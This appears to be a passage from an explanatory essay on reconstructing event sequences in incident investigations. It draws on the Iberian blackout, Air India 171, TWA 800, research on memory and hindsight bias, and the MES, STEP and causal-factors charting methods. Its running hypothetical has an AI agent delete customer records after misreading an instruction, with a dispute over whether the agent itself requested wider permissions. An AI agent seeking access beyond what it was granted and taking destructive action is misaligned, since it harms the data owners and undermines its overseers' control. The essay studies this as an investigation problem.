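| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants supplying 208 megawatts disconnect; net demand on local grids rises by about 317 megawatts |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | The three large losses remove another 2,010 megawatts |
| 12:33:18–12:33:21 | Voltage rises sharply in southern Spain, then in Portugal; more power stations disconnect in a cascade |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
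| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses |

In the grid incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April, 27 seconds passed between the first large loss and the collapse, and most of the cascade occurred in the last six. In the final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026), the panel wrote that the exact sequence of many events was difficult to determine because "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy".

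The panel could still establish how the grid as a whole failed. According to ENTSO-E (2026), voltage rose quickly, power stations disconnected in a cascade, and the blackout followed. Many instruments record changes this large, so an error in one clock matters little. The first two large losses were also 19 seconds apart, so even an error of several seconds would not reverse their order.

Individual power stations often lacked adequate records. The panel could not identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their fault recordings were missing. The owners all gave this reason. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that Portugal and France had delivered their data on time, while the panel had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several distribution companies and generators in Spain.

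These gaps affect the dispute over whether stations disconnected before or after the local voltage passed the permitted limit. To settle this for a given station, an investigator needs to know when its protection system acted and what the local voltage was at that moment. A fault recording would normally contain both. Without one, measurements from elsewhere on the grid may show roughly when the station's output disappeared, but even with more accurate clocks they would not establish whether it was entitled to disconnect.

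The cause of the early rise in net demand is uncertain for the same reason. Net demand is what customers use minus what small local generators, such as rooftop solar panels, supply, so it rises if people switch on more appliances or if the solar panels switch off. The expert panel could measure the 317-megawatt change but could not determine how much came from each. If rooftop solar panels were responsible, the loss of generation began earlier and was larger than the list of known disconnections indicates.

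The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal had too few phasor measurement units to fully reconstruct the oscillations earlier that day. These devices measure voltage and current waves many times a second and mark each measurement with satellite time, so engineers can compare distant points on a grid.

The panel still made recommendations on voltage control, power stations' protection settings and data exchange, because for these it only needed to know that each weakness had contributed. A court dividing the cost between a station's owner and the grid operator might also need to know the order of two events at that station, and for some stations it may no longer be possible to recover that order.

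### The one-second gap on Air India 171

Most of the times in the dispute over Air India Flight 171 come from a single recorder. The Boeing 787 carried two, but according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the rear one was too badly damaged for a conventional download. The front one, which has its own backup power, preserved the data and two hours of audio. The bureau puts lift-off at 08:08:39 UTC and says the fuel switches moved to "cutoff" immediately after 08:08:42, "one after another with a time gap of 01 sec".

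This wording suggests that the recorder captured two separate movements, but whether it did depends on how often it read each switch. A flight recorder usually stores a switch's position at fixed intervals, so the switch moved at some point between the last reading in the old position and the first in the new one. The minimum US standards, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012), call for reading each engine's fuel cutoff lever once a second where the recorder has capacity. They also call for reading hydraulic pressure every two seconds and the state of the main electrical circuits every four. The accident aircraft's recorder may have taken readings more often.

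On a pilots' forum, BugBear (2025) asked in *Quick question* whether two switches that moved together could be recorded as moving a second apart. Another contributor answered by describing a simplified recorder that reads each switch once a second, the engine 1 switch at 0.0 seconds, 1.0 seconds and so on, and the engine 2 switch at 0.3, 1.3 and so on. The first two rows of the table are that contributor's examples, and the third applies the same recorder to a new case.

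| Engine 1 switch moves | Engine 2 switch moves | Recorded for engine 1 | Recorded for engine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |

In the first two cases, the switches move at the same time but appear in the recording 0.3 or 0.7 seconds apart. In the third, the engine 1 switch moves first, but the recording shows the engine 2 switch moving first. In general, the true gap can differ from the recorded gap by up to one sampling interval.

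If the recorder took one reading per second, a recorded gap of one second could reflect a true gap of anywhere from zero to two seconds. The bureau gave the gap as a whole number, so it may have rounded up a recorded gap of, say, 0.7 seconds. In that case the switches could have moved at the same instant, or in the opposite order. If the recorder took four readings per second, a gap of about one second would establish which switch moved first. The bureau could settle this by publishing the sampling times. But no sampling rate can show what moved the switches, and the preliminary report drew no conclusion on that.

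The Federation of Indian Pilots says simulator tests show that the emergency turbine could not have supplied hydraulic power as early as 08:08:47 if the fuel cutoff had triggered it. The Wire reported the federation's figure for the delay as 10 to 14 seconds after engine failure, while The Free Press Journal's *AI 171 crash pilots body demands simulator tests on Boeing 787* gave it as about 18 seconds after the fuel stopped, compared with four in the preliminary report. The federation concludes that an electrical or other system fault deployed the turbine before the fuel cutoff.

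The recorder's sampling rate cannot account for a difference this large. The recorded interval between the first switch movement and the turbine starting to supply hydraulic power is about five seconds. At the minimum US rates, the switch could have moved up to a second before the recorder registered it. The same standards allow another second of misalignment between measurements, and rounding could add one more. The true interval might be about eight seconds, still less than the shortest of the federation's figures.

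The way the federation counts back to the trigger weakens its argument. The Free Press Journal's *RAT deployment CVR anomaly pilots body flags 5 theories* reports that the federation divides the 18 seconds into 12 for the engines to slow down enough and then six for the turbine to deploy. The 12 seconds apply only if slowing engines triggered the turbine, which the federation disputes. If an electrical fault triggered it directly, only the last six seconds should count, which puts the trigger at about 08:08:41, one second before the recorded fuel cutoff. The lawyer D. Michael Andrews subtracted all 18 seconds and put the trigger 13 seconds before the cutoff. Sampling and rounding could produce a one-second difference, so on the federation's figures the recorder might not show whether the trigger or the cutoff came first.

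If the simulator matches a real 787, the tests could still be evidence against the bureau's sequence, since they suggest that the turbine would have taken too long to deploy after a fuel cutoff. According to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, India's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that four simulation tests had taken place, and the federation may submit its own evidence to the bureau. The turbine can also deploy without an engine failure. IMPO's *Midair Emergency Sparks New Alarm Over Safety of Boeing Dreamliner* describes another Air India 787 on which it deployed in flight while the electrical and hydraulic readings were normal. This makes an early deployment on Flight 171 possible, but does not show that one occurred.

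According to the bureau, airport cameras showed the turbine deploying during the initial climb, immediately after lift-off. A picture of the turbine already out gives only the latest time it could have deployed. A clear picture of the aircraft on the runway with the turbine still stowed would give the earliest time and rule out Andrews's time of 08:08:29, when the aircraft was still accelerating along the ground. If the stills that Andrews cites do show the turbine deployed while the aircraft was still on the runway, the fuel cutoff recorded at 08:08:42 cannot have triggered it. In either case, investigators can use the aircraft's position to establish the order, even if the camera's clock is wrong.

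The Wire also reports an argument about when the engines began to restart. The recorder shows the switches returning to "run" at 08:08:52 and 08:08:56, and the bureau describes both engines attempting to recover after that. Engineers consulted by The Wire argue that the engines were by then turning too slowly to restart. They conclude that any attempt must have come between about 08:08:45 and 08:08:50, when the engines' computers could have made one automatically. But an automatic restart requires the switches to be in "run", and the recorder shows both in "cutoff" at that time. Either the recorded signal did not match the switches' physical position, or there was no attempt that early. A recorded time for the first rise in fuel flow or engine temperature would help show which.

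By July 2026, investigators had found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). This limits the explanations for how the switches moved but does not establish when the turbine deployed. On November 18, the government told the Supreme Court that the final report was two to three weeks away (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026).

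### Witnesses and the order of events

People can notice things that no instrument records, and sometimes their accounts are the only evidence of what happened after the recorders stopped. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Its recorders stopped at 20:31:12. Many people on the shore and in boats saw what followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 736 witness accounts, and 258 mentioned a streak of light. Many of these witnesses said the streak ended in an explosion or fireball, which led some people to suspect a missile.

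The NTSB's final report, published in 2000, concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded. It could not identify the ignition source with certainty, but considered a short circuit the most likely. The location of the wreckage on the seabed supported the conclusion that the break-up began at the tank. The first pieces to fall from an aircraft in flight land farthest back along its path, and these came from around the centre tank and the fuselage just in front of it. The nose lay farther along the path, and most of the wings and rear fuselage lay farther still.

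The NTSB then placed the streak after the first explosion. Once the nose had fallen off, the rest of the aircraft flew on, trailing burning fuel. Most of the witnesses who reported a streak had probably seen this burning fuel. The fireball came later, as the aircraft broke up further. On this account, a witness could have correctly reported that the streak came before the fireball, and erred only in assuming that the fireball began the accident. The tank explosion that began the sequence may have been barely visible from the shore.

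The distance also made the order hard to judge, because sound takes about 47 seconds to travel ten miles. Someone ten miles away who looked up on hearing the first explosion would have been looking about 47 seconds after it happened, when most of the break-up was over. Such a witness might truthfully report a bang followed by a fireball, although the fireball had nothing to do with that bang. A nearby pilot gave more useful evidence by radioing a report of an explosion at 20:31:50. The recording shows that the pilot had seen a fireball by then, 38 seconds after the aircraft's recorders stopped.

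Several witnesses described a streak that rose almost vertically or started near the surface, which fits the NTSB's explanation poorly. FBI agents conducted most of the early interviews and wrote summaries instead of verbatim transcripts, so later investigators could not always recover the witnesses' own words. In 2013 a group that included former accident investigators asked the NTSB to reconsider, citing witnesses and radar data. The NTSB refused in 2014 because it found that the petition did not show the agency's conclusions to be wrong.

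The witnesses to TWA 800 may have remembered the order correctly but misunderstood which explosion they saw. In other cases, memory gets the order wrong. William Friedman (1993), in *Memory for the Time of Past Events*, reviewed the research and found little sign that memories carry anything like a time stamp. People mostly work out when something happened from what else they remember, such as the weather or where they were living. They can therefore be right about the hour and wrong about the month, as Friedman had found among people asked about an Ohio earthquake nine months later.

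Mistakes about order also follow a pattern. James Nairne (1992), in *The Loss of Positional Certainty in Long-Term Memory*, had people rate words for pleasantness and later, without warning, asked them to put the words back in order. The delay ranged from 30 seconds to a day. When people misplaced a word, they tended to put it close to its true position, though less so as the delay grew. This suggests that a witness is more reliable about the broad course of an accident than about the order of neighbouring events, which is often what disputes are about.

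Switching between tasks may also make it harder for witnesses to remember the order of events. Sarah DuBrow and Lila Davachi (2013), in *The Influence of Context Boundaries on Memory for the Sequential Order of Events*, showed people series of faces and objects and then asked which of two pictures had appeared more recently. People did better when both pictures came from an uninterrupted run of one category than when the category had changed between them. During an accident, an engineer may switch many times between alarms, and may later recall the order of steps within each task well but be unsure which alarm came first.

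In *Time Reordered* (2016), Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado tested whether beliefs about causes can change the order of events that people report. They showed people an animation in which three objects appeared to knock into each other in a row, except that the third object started moving before the second, its apparent cause. Many viewers reported that the second object had moved before the third. When asked to pick out the clip they had just watched, they tended to choose one in which the cause came first.

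The events in these clips took place within moments of each other, and the viewers had little at stake. Someone who watches an aircraft burn for most of a minute has more time to take in the order. The experiment also could not establish whether viewers saw the wrong order, remembered it wrongly or inferred it when asked. An interviewer can do little about the first but can guard against the other two by asking first what the witness saw and only then what caused it, and by writing down the answer before the witness hears anyone else's explanation.

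## Hindsight bias and the choice of events

Investigators almost always know how an incident ended before they start reading the logs. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was once you know it happened. Suppose the engineers in the storage example would have put the chance of losing customer records that Tuesday at 1 in 1,000. They show hindsight bias if they look at the same information a week later and say that any competent engineer would have put it at 1 in 10.

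Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its result. Suppose an administrator postpones a backup by an hour to install an urgent security update, and an agent deletes the records within that hour. The deletion doesn't change how good the decision was, but a reviewer may now call the decision reckless. This may happen even if the reviewer accepts that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, so outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias.

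People can also learn from an outcome without bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, imagines a judge who has studied four nearly identical wars, where one side won two of them. When that side wins a fifth war, the judge may reasonably raise the estimate of its chances above 50%. A simple count would give three in five, or 60%. The judge shows hindsight bias only by claiming to have put the chances at 60% before the fifth war.

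Learning and hindsight bias may come from the same mental process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues, in which people estimated values for various objects and then learned some of the true ones. They remembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than those estimates were, even for objects whose true values they had not seen. They also made better estimates for new objects. An engineer who has just learned how a deletion can spread may likewise be better at preventing the next one but worse at recalling how the warning signs looked beforehand.

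### Fischhoff's experiments

In a later chapter, *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. The book described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been very hard to pick out before the attack.

For his first experiment, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage came with four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

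Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In every comparison, the group that had read about an outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. Those who had read of a British victory gave great weight to British officers having learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought this rather irrelevant. Relevance ratings depended on the reported outcome in all six versions. This result matters more for incident reports than the shift in probabilities does, because a writer has to decide which events are relevant enough to include.

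The first experiment could not show whether the students were biased or had learned from the outcome. In the second, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students had. In the third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students would answer, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. An investigator with the same bias would overestimate what the people in an incident could have known.

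### The size of the effect

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who does not know it does. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17. With groups of equal size, that is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two analyses roughly agree, although Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the effect small.

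The average may overstate the effect on investigators. Both analyses found especially large effects in studies that used almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to an investigator's material. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, and incident reports concern bad outcomes.

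Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect among 890 people, with an average *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, recorded their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not, and an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12.

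In a 2026 study that Rubin quotes, Hartmut Blank and colleagues tested whether scientists who register their predictions in advance are less prone to hindsight bias. They found no support for this and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Readers can therefore reasonably suspect hindsight bias in an incident report, but they cannot assume that it affected any particular one.

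### Doctors and accident investigators

Experiments on professionals more often measure outcome bias than hindsight bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

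*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports outcome and hindsight bias among emergency physicians and general practitioners. In three of four cases, doctors who had read of a bad outcome judged the care more harshly and thought the outcome had been more likely. In the fourth case, about a headache, the outcome made no significant difference, possibly because all the doctors recognised that it was rare.

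Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people, including 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation, to read about three invented hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm, and death. Average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 for the mildest outcome to 3.25 for a death. Among the experts, the number who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 6 to 10. Ratings of how avoidable the incident had been stayed at about 4 out of 5, even though participants blamed staff more when the patient died.

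Professional investigators may also favour one kind of cause. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave investigators and students a summary of a workplace incident, written so that the evidence pointed equally to a worker and a tyre. Both groups attributed more of the cause to the worker. When MacLean and Dror combined their results with those of two earlier studies that used the same summary, the tendency was much stronger among professionals (*d* = 0.97) than among the comparison group (*d* = 0.32). The professionals nevertheless believed they were objective. All the participants knew the incident had happened, so the experiment cannot show how much of this tendency came from hindsight.

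### From judging events to choosing them

These experiments measured judgements of likelihood, quality, blame or cause. Participants read finished descriptions and did not have to put the events in order, so the results cannot show that knowing an outcome makes people put events in the wrong order. *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (Woodcock, Drury and colleagues, 2005) points out a related weakness in earlier research on investigators. Real investigators must decide what information to seek as well as how to interpret it, and the paper develops simulated investigations to study both.

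Knowing the outcome could still distort a sequence indirectly. An investigator may work backwards from the harm, keep only the events that lead to it, stop at a convenient first event, or fill gaps with what they assume must have happened.

Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it to the situation that preceded it, though he offered this as a possible explanation and did not test it. He compared it to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone coming from the entrance might get lost. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that searching backwards makes a confused situation look like a series of simple choices, each of which someone got wrong.

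Investigators often express such choices as counterfactuals, statements of what someone could have done earlier to avoid the harm. Dekker quotes one from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 1994 airliner crash in Charlotte, North Carolina. The Board wrote that the aircraft could have escaped a sudden change in the wind if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a certain thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements can help identify future precautions, but objects to using them to explain why the crew acted as they did. The but-for test is also counterfactual, but it tests only whether the harm depended on an event, so an investigator can apply it and still agree with Dekker.

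van Rooij (2024), in *Counterfactuals and their implications*, tested whether these statements influence readers. People with aviation experience read an accident report either with or without them, then answered questions about the operator and about the role of the wider system. The statements had no significant effect on either. The study, a master's thesis, examined how people read reports, so it leaves open whether searching backwards changes which events an investigator finds.

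The tendency to keep only the events that lead to the harm has the most direct experimental support, since Fischhoff's students changed their ratings of the same facts depending on the outcome they had read. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) observed something similar among doctors in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*. Groups discussed a patient's case and learned only halfway through whether it had ended in homicide, in suicide or without harm. Those who learned of a homicide began to highlight passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before. The doctors' preferred plans for the patient did not change. The results are preliminary and come from only ten doctors.

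Dekker finds the same kind of selection in the official report on an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators explained the crew's errors partly by haste. Their evidence included the captain's request at 21:26:01 to keep the speed up, and a four-second exchange starting at 21:36:38 in which the pilots agreed to use a different runway. The evidence came from more than half an hour of flight, and Dekker argues that each remark had its own context, which was lost when the remarks were grouped together. This could make the account misleading even if all the times were correct.

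Leaving out an event can also change which failure appears to come first. If the supplier in the storage example left the wider permissions out of its report, the backup failure would be listed first, although the order of the remaining events would not change.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators tend to stop searching when they reach a familiar cause that has a known remedy. Dekker adds that investigators should say where their account starts and why. Both are arguments, not experimental findings. Hindsight alone does not determine the starting point. The grid operator and the power companies all knew the outcome of the Iberian blackout, yet they began their accounts with events that were days apart. Their interests could explain this difference at least as well as hindsight.

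In the storage example, the only record of the backup failure has no timestamp. A writer who believes the failure made the loss permanent may fill this gap by placing the failure before the deletion, because the story seems to make sense only in that order. Researchers have tested parts of this process. For example, *Time Reordered* tested the reordering of causes and effects.

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed that people also add details that fit what they believe about an event. They showed people a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 14% of the "hit" group and 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Neither experiment varied whether people knew an outcome, and neither tested investigators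 who could check a timed log.

### Reconstructing events forwards

Dekker's alternative is to begin with what people knew at the time and work forwards. His main assumption is that people's actions made sense to them, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was. The investigator's task is therefore to find out why. Dekker proposes five steps:

1. List what people did and how the system changed, in the language they use for their own work, and arrange the list by time and place.
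2. Divide a long sequence into episodes.
3. For each episode, establish how the situation was changing and what information was available.
4. Work out what people were trying to do, what they were paying attention to and what they knew.
5. Describe the events in more general terms, linking each conclusion to specific evidence.

Dekker distinguishes information that was available from information that people could realistically have noticed. In the storage example, the monitor sent its last hourly signal at 14:00 and missed the one due at 15:00. An investigator working forwards would find that no signal was overdue when the deletion came at 14:31. If staff could see only the signals, they had no reason to suspect a fault at that point. An investigator working backwards might still write that they failed to notice that the monitor had stopped.

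Investigators cannot unlearn the outcome, however, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that trying to ignore it does little good. They also need it to judge which events are relevant. A company's computers may record thousands of events in a day, and investigators can tell that a failed backup matters and a jammed printer doesn't only because they know that records were lost. Dekker's own method also depends on the outcome, because he suggests starting with an action close to the accident that the investigator thinks set the rest in motion, and nobody could identify that action without knowing about the accident.

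This objection weakens the claim that a forward account is free of hindsight, but the method is still useful. Investigators can use the outcome to decide which records to collect without using it to decide what people knew. They can also establish the order of two events from clocks and messages, whose contents do not depend on how the incident ended. Dekker supports the method with argument and examples, but not with an experiment showing that it produces more accurate sequences. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective in the journal that published Fischhoff's experiments, says only that the general approach of helping people reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

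### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to the same retrospective. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, found that asking people to consider how events could have turned out differently reduced the bias. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, across the literature, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Their comparison pooled different methods, so one of them might still work.

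An investigator could apply the same idea to the order of events, for example by supposing that the backup failed *after* the deletion and checking whether any record rules that out.

An organisation could withhold the outcome from some of its analysts so that it cannot bias them. But a request to examine a log already suggests that something went wrong, and a log that breaks off at 14:30 suggests that it happened around then. Mixing in logs from uneventful days would hide the outcome better. It would also show whether a supposed warning sign, such as a failed backup, is common when nothing goes wrong. The same precaution could help with AI systems that diagnose agent failures, since their instructions often state that the run failed.

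Alternatively, analysts could list the important events before learning the outcome and revise the list afterwards, following the procedure that Hadjioannou and colleagues used with doctors. Some changes would reflect bias and others a better understanding of what mattered, but readers could see and question each one. No experiment described here tested whether either arrangement makes a sequence more accurate.

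Training has reduced a related bias, tunnel vision, which is the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave professional investigators and students a mock investigation and told them that either a worker or a machine had a poor safety record. This information biased both groups' responses, and teaching them about tunnel vision reduced the effect. The training addressed prior beliefs about the worker or machine, so it may not reduce bias from knowing the outcome. Investigators' methods of analysis can also influence what they find.

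Another proposal is to establish the timeline before anyone discusses causes. The closest test is MacLean and Schael's experiment in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*. Professional investigators and students received biasing background information and then a witness statement that mixed possible facts with opinions. Some separated the facts from the opinions before judging the statement and the likely causes, and others did so afterwards. Those who separated them first mistook fewer opinions for facts, but their judgements about causes did not differ from the others'.

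Fixing the timeline first may therefore produce a cleaner chronology without changing the conclusion investigators draw from it. If they keep the original timeline, readers can at least check which events the investigators added, removed or moved after settling on a cause.

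## Methods for reconstructing a sequence, and how far analysts agree

After investigators collect logs, wreckage and interviews, they have to arrange this evidence into a sequence. Several charting methods provide rules for what to enter as an event, where to put it, and when to draw an arrow from one event to another. The order on a finished chart may be based on clock times, on physical necessity (one event could not have happened until another had) or only on the analyst's judgement, and some methods make it easier than others for a reader to tell which basis was used.

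### A row for every actor

Ludwig Benner developed Multilinear Events Sequencing (MES) after observing and experimenting with investigations at the US National Transportation Safety Board and elsewhere. Benner (2003), in *Investigating Investigation Methodologies*, describes a chart modelled on a musical score, with a row for each actor and time running from left to right. An actor may be a person or an object, such as a machine or a tyre. The premise, according to Zotov, in *Multi Linear Events Sequencing*, is that during an accident "everybody and everything has to be somewhere, and doing something". The analyst works roughly as follows:

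1. Choose where the chart starts and ends. It starts with the first disturbance of the normal course of events and ends when the damage has stopped.
2. Write each event as one actor performing one action, with its start and end times, its place and the source of the evidence.
3. Put each entry in its actor's row, at the point where the action began.
4. Check that every entry in a row comes after the entries to its left.
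5. Draw arrows to each event from the earlier events that produced it, and test them. Each earlier event must be necessary for the later one. Together they must be sufficient, meaning that once they had all happened, the later event had to follow.
6. Where a test fails, mark the gap and look for evidence to fill it.

Clock times establish the order of events where they exist, but Zotov stresses that the analyst mainly needs to know which action came first. Physical evidence can sometimes show this without clock times. Benner tried the method on a US Chemical Safety Board report about a plastics plant where three workers died when the cover blew off a tank. Half of the cover's 44 bolts had broken, and Benner inferred that a technician had removed the other 22 before the cover blew off.

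The analyst marks uncertainty on the chart. Benner uses one colour for inferred events, another for doubtful ones, and dashed arrows for doubtful links. The analyst must also name a source for every event, which reveals where a report has none. The Chemical Safety Board's report did not give a source for every event, and Benner notes that readers therefore cannot confirm its account of operations just before the explosion.

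In entries, Benner bans passive verbs, plural actors such as "the crew", judgemental words such as "incorrectly", and statements of what did not happen. Zotov gives an example of a passive verb from the official report on the 1995 crash of an Ansett New Zealand airliner near Palmerston North. According to the report, the power levers "were retarded", which leaves out who moved them.

Zotov found a larger problem when charting the rest of that report. The crew had been trying to lower a stuck wheel. The report's history of the flight ends with the first officer pulling a release handle, an alarm warning that the ground was close, and the aircraft hitting the ground. Zotov could not justify drawing a causal arrow between any two of these events, since pulling the handle did not set off the alarm and the alarm did not cause the crash. A reader could still easily take them for a causal chain.

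Other parts of the report supplied the missing links. The warning system detected that the aircraft was closing with the ground, and the alarm sounded about five seconds before impact. The captain then pulled the control column, but too late. The system should have given 17 seconds of warning, and nothing in the chart explained why it had not. Zotov marked this remaining gap with question marks.

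Zotov also found an error in the reported order while checking the transcript of the cockpit recording for evidence to support two inferred entries. In the report's history of the flight, the first officer notices the undercarriage warning, but the transcript shows that the captain noticed it first. Zotov considers the error minor.

Benner and Zotov both advocate the charting method, but neither compared it with a careful reading of the same report without a chart. Their examples show that charting can reveal gaps and errors in the order of events, but not how many of these an ordinary reviewer would have missed.

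Advocates of MES recommend deleting events that have no causal link to the rest, which can remove evidence about order. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter, applies the method to a fire in the engine room of the cargo ship *Nanticoke* on July 20, 1999. The chief engineer inspected the generators at 15:15 and found nothing wrong, then discovered the fire shortly after 16:00. Under the rule, the analyst should delete the inspection because it did not contribute to the fire, even though it is the evidence that the fire had not taken hold by 15:15. The chapter suggests that analysts who delete such events should at least record that they did so and why.

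### The storage incident on a STEP chart

Benner and a colleague, Hendrick, later revised MES into Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP). STEP keeps the rows, the time axis and the tests, but investigators also fill in a card for each event, recording its duration, location and evidence. The main change is that STEP leaves out conditions, the lasting circumstances that early MES charts could include.

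A single-line account of the storage incident might read, "The backup failed, the agent received wider permissions, the monitor stopped, and the agent misread its instruction and deleted the records." It reads smoothly and seems complete. The table lists the same events in rows, using only the times the records support. A question mark means the event may belong in that column.

| Actor | Before 14:20 | 14:20 | 14:20–14:31 | 14:31 | After 14:31 |
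|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission system | Widens agent's access? | | Widens agent's access? | | |
| Agent | | Misreads instruction | | Sends delete command | |
| Storage service | | | | Deletes records | |
| Monitor | Stops? | | Stops? | | Stops? |
| Backup job | Ends in an error? | | Ends in an error? | | Ends in an error? |

The analyst now tests whether the causes shown by the arrows were necessary and sufficient. The delete command was necessary for the deletion but not sufficient, because the storage service would have refused it under the agent's old permissions. The deletion therefore needs a second arrow, from the permission system. That system widens access only on request, and no row contains a request, so the analyst has to add one made by an unknown actor at an unknown time.

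The phrase "the agent received wider permissions" hid this gap in the single-line account, because it makes sense even if nobody asked for them. But the two reports differ mainly over who made the missing request, an administrator or the agent. The chart does not show which report is right, but the investigator now knows to look for evidence such as the administrator's emails or network records of requests from the agent's machine.

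Unlike the table, which otherwise follows STEP, a strict STEP chart gives each event a single position and has no symbol for alternatives. An analyst who does not know when the backup failed must still put the failure somewhere, and a reader may mistake that position for a finding. The *Nanticoke* chart has a similar difficulty. Either of two hot engine parts could have ignited the fuel, so the chart names the whole generator as the actor. STEP's developers prefer a question mark to an explicit "either/or", which they think suggests uncertainty about what happened rather than uncertainty in the description. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* finds this distinction hard to interpret.

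STEP's ban on stating what did not happen also makes software failures awkward to describe. The backup's failure was harmful because no copy of the records existed, and the monitor's because nobody received an alert. STEP can show a job ending in an error or a program stopping, but its rows cannot include the missing copy or the missing alert. The ban is deliberate, since a claim about what someone failed to do usually depends on a view of what they should have done. According to the handbook chapter, nobody has tested whether including such statements biases an analysis.

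### Events and causal factors charts

Many investigators instead use events and causal factors charts, which the US Department of Energy and NASA have recommended. The analyst arranges the main events in a line from left to right, ending with the harm, and adds branches for events that contributed to them. Conditions go above or below the events they affected. The analyst then applies the but-for test to each item to separate causal factors from background. Other techniques can help the analyst find items to add. In barrier analysis, for example, the analyst examines each protective measure and how it failed.

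Items on the chart run from left to right in the order they happened, but there is no time scale, so two neighbouring events may have been a second or a month apart. The chart also need not show how the analyst decided the order. The analyst may have compared synchronised clocks or simply chosen the order that made sense as a story. By convention, a dashed outline marks an event or condition that the analyst has presumed without firm evidence, but it does not show doubt about when something happened. Benner, whose own method is a rival, adds that these charts allow ambiguous entries and require fewer logical tests, which leaves more to the investigator's judgement.

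Conditions can explain things that a list of actions cannot. On the *Nanticoke*, an engineer reused an old gasket because there were no spares on board. On a STEP chart, that explanation would have to go in the notes on a card. Benner came to distrust conditions because investigators used them arbitrarily, sometimes to bring in background that nobody could verify and sometimes to make an event look less important. He also argued that a condition stays the same until an action changes it, so the analyst should chart the action.

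Benner's argument is good for questions about order. In the storage incident, an analyst could attach the condition "agent has wide permissions" to the deletion. The supplier and the company would both accept that condition, and the chart would be correct, but it would not show their dispute over whether the permissions changed before or after the misreading.

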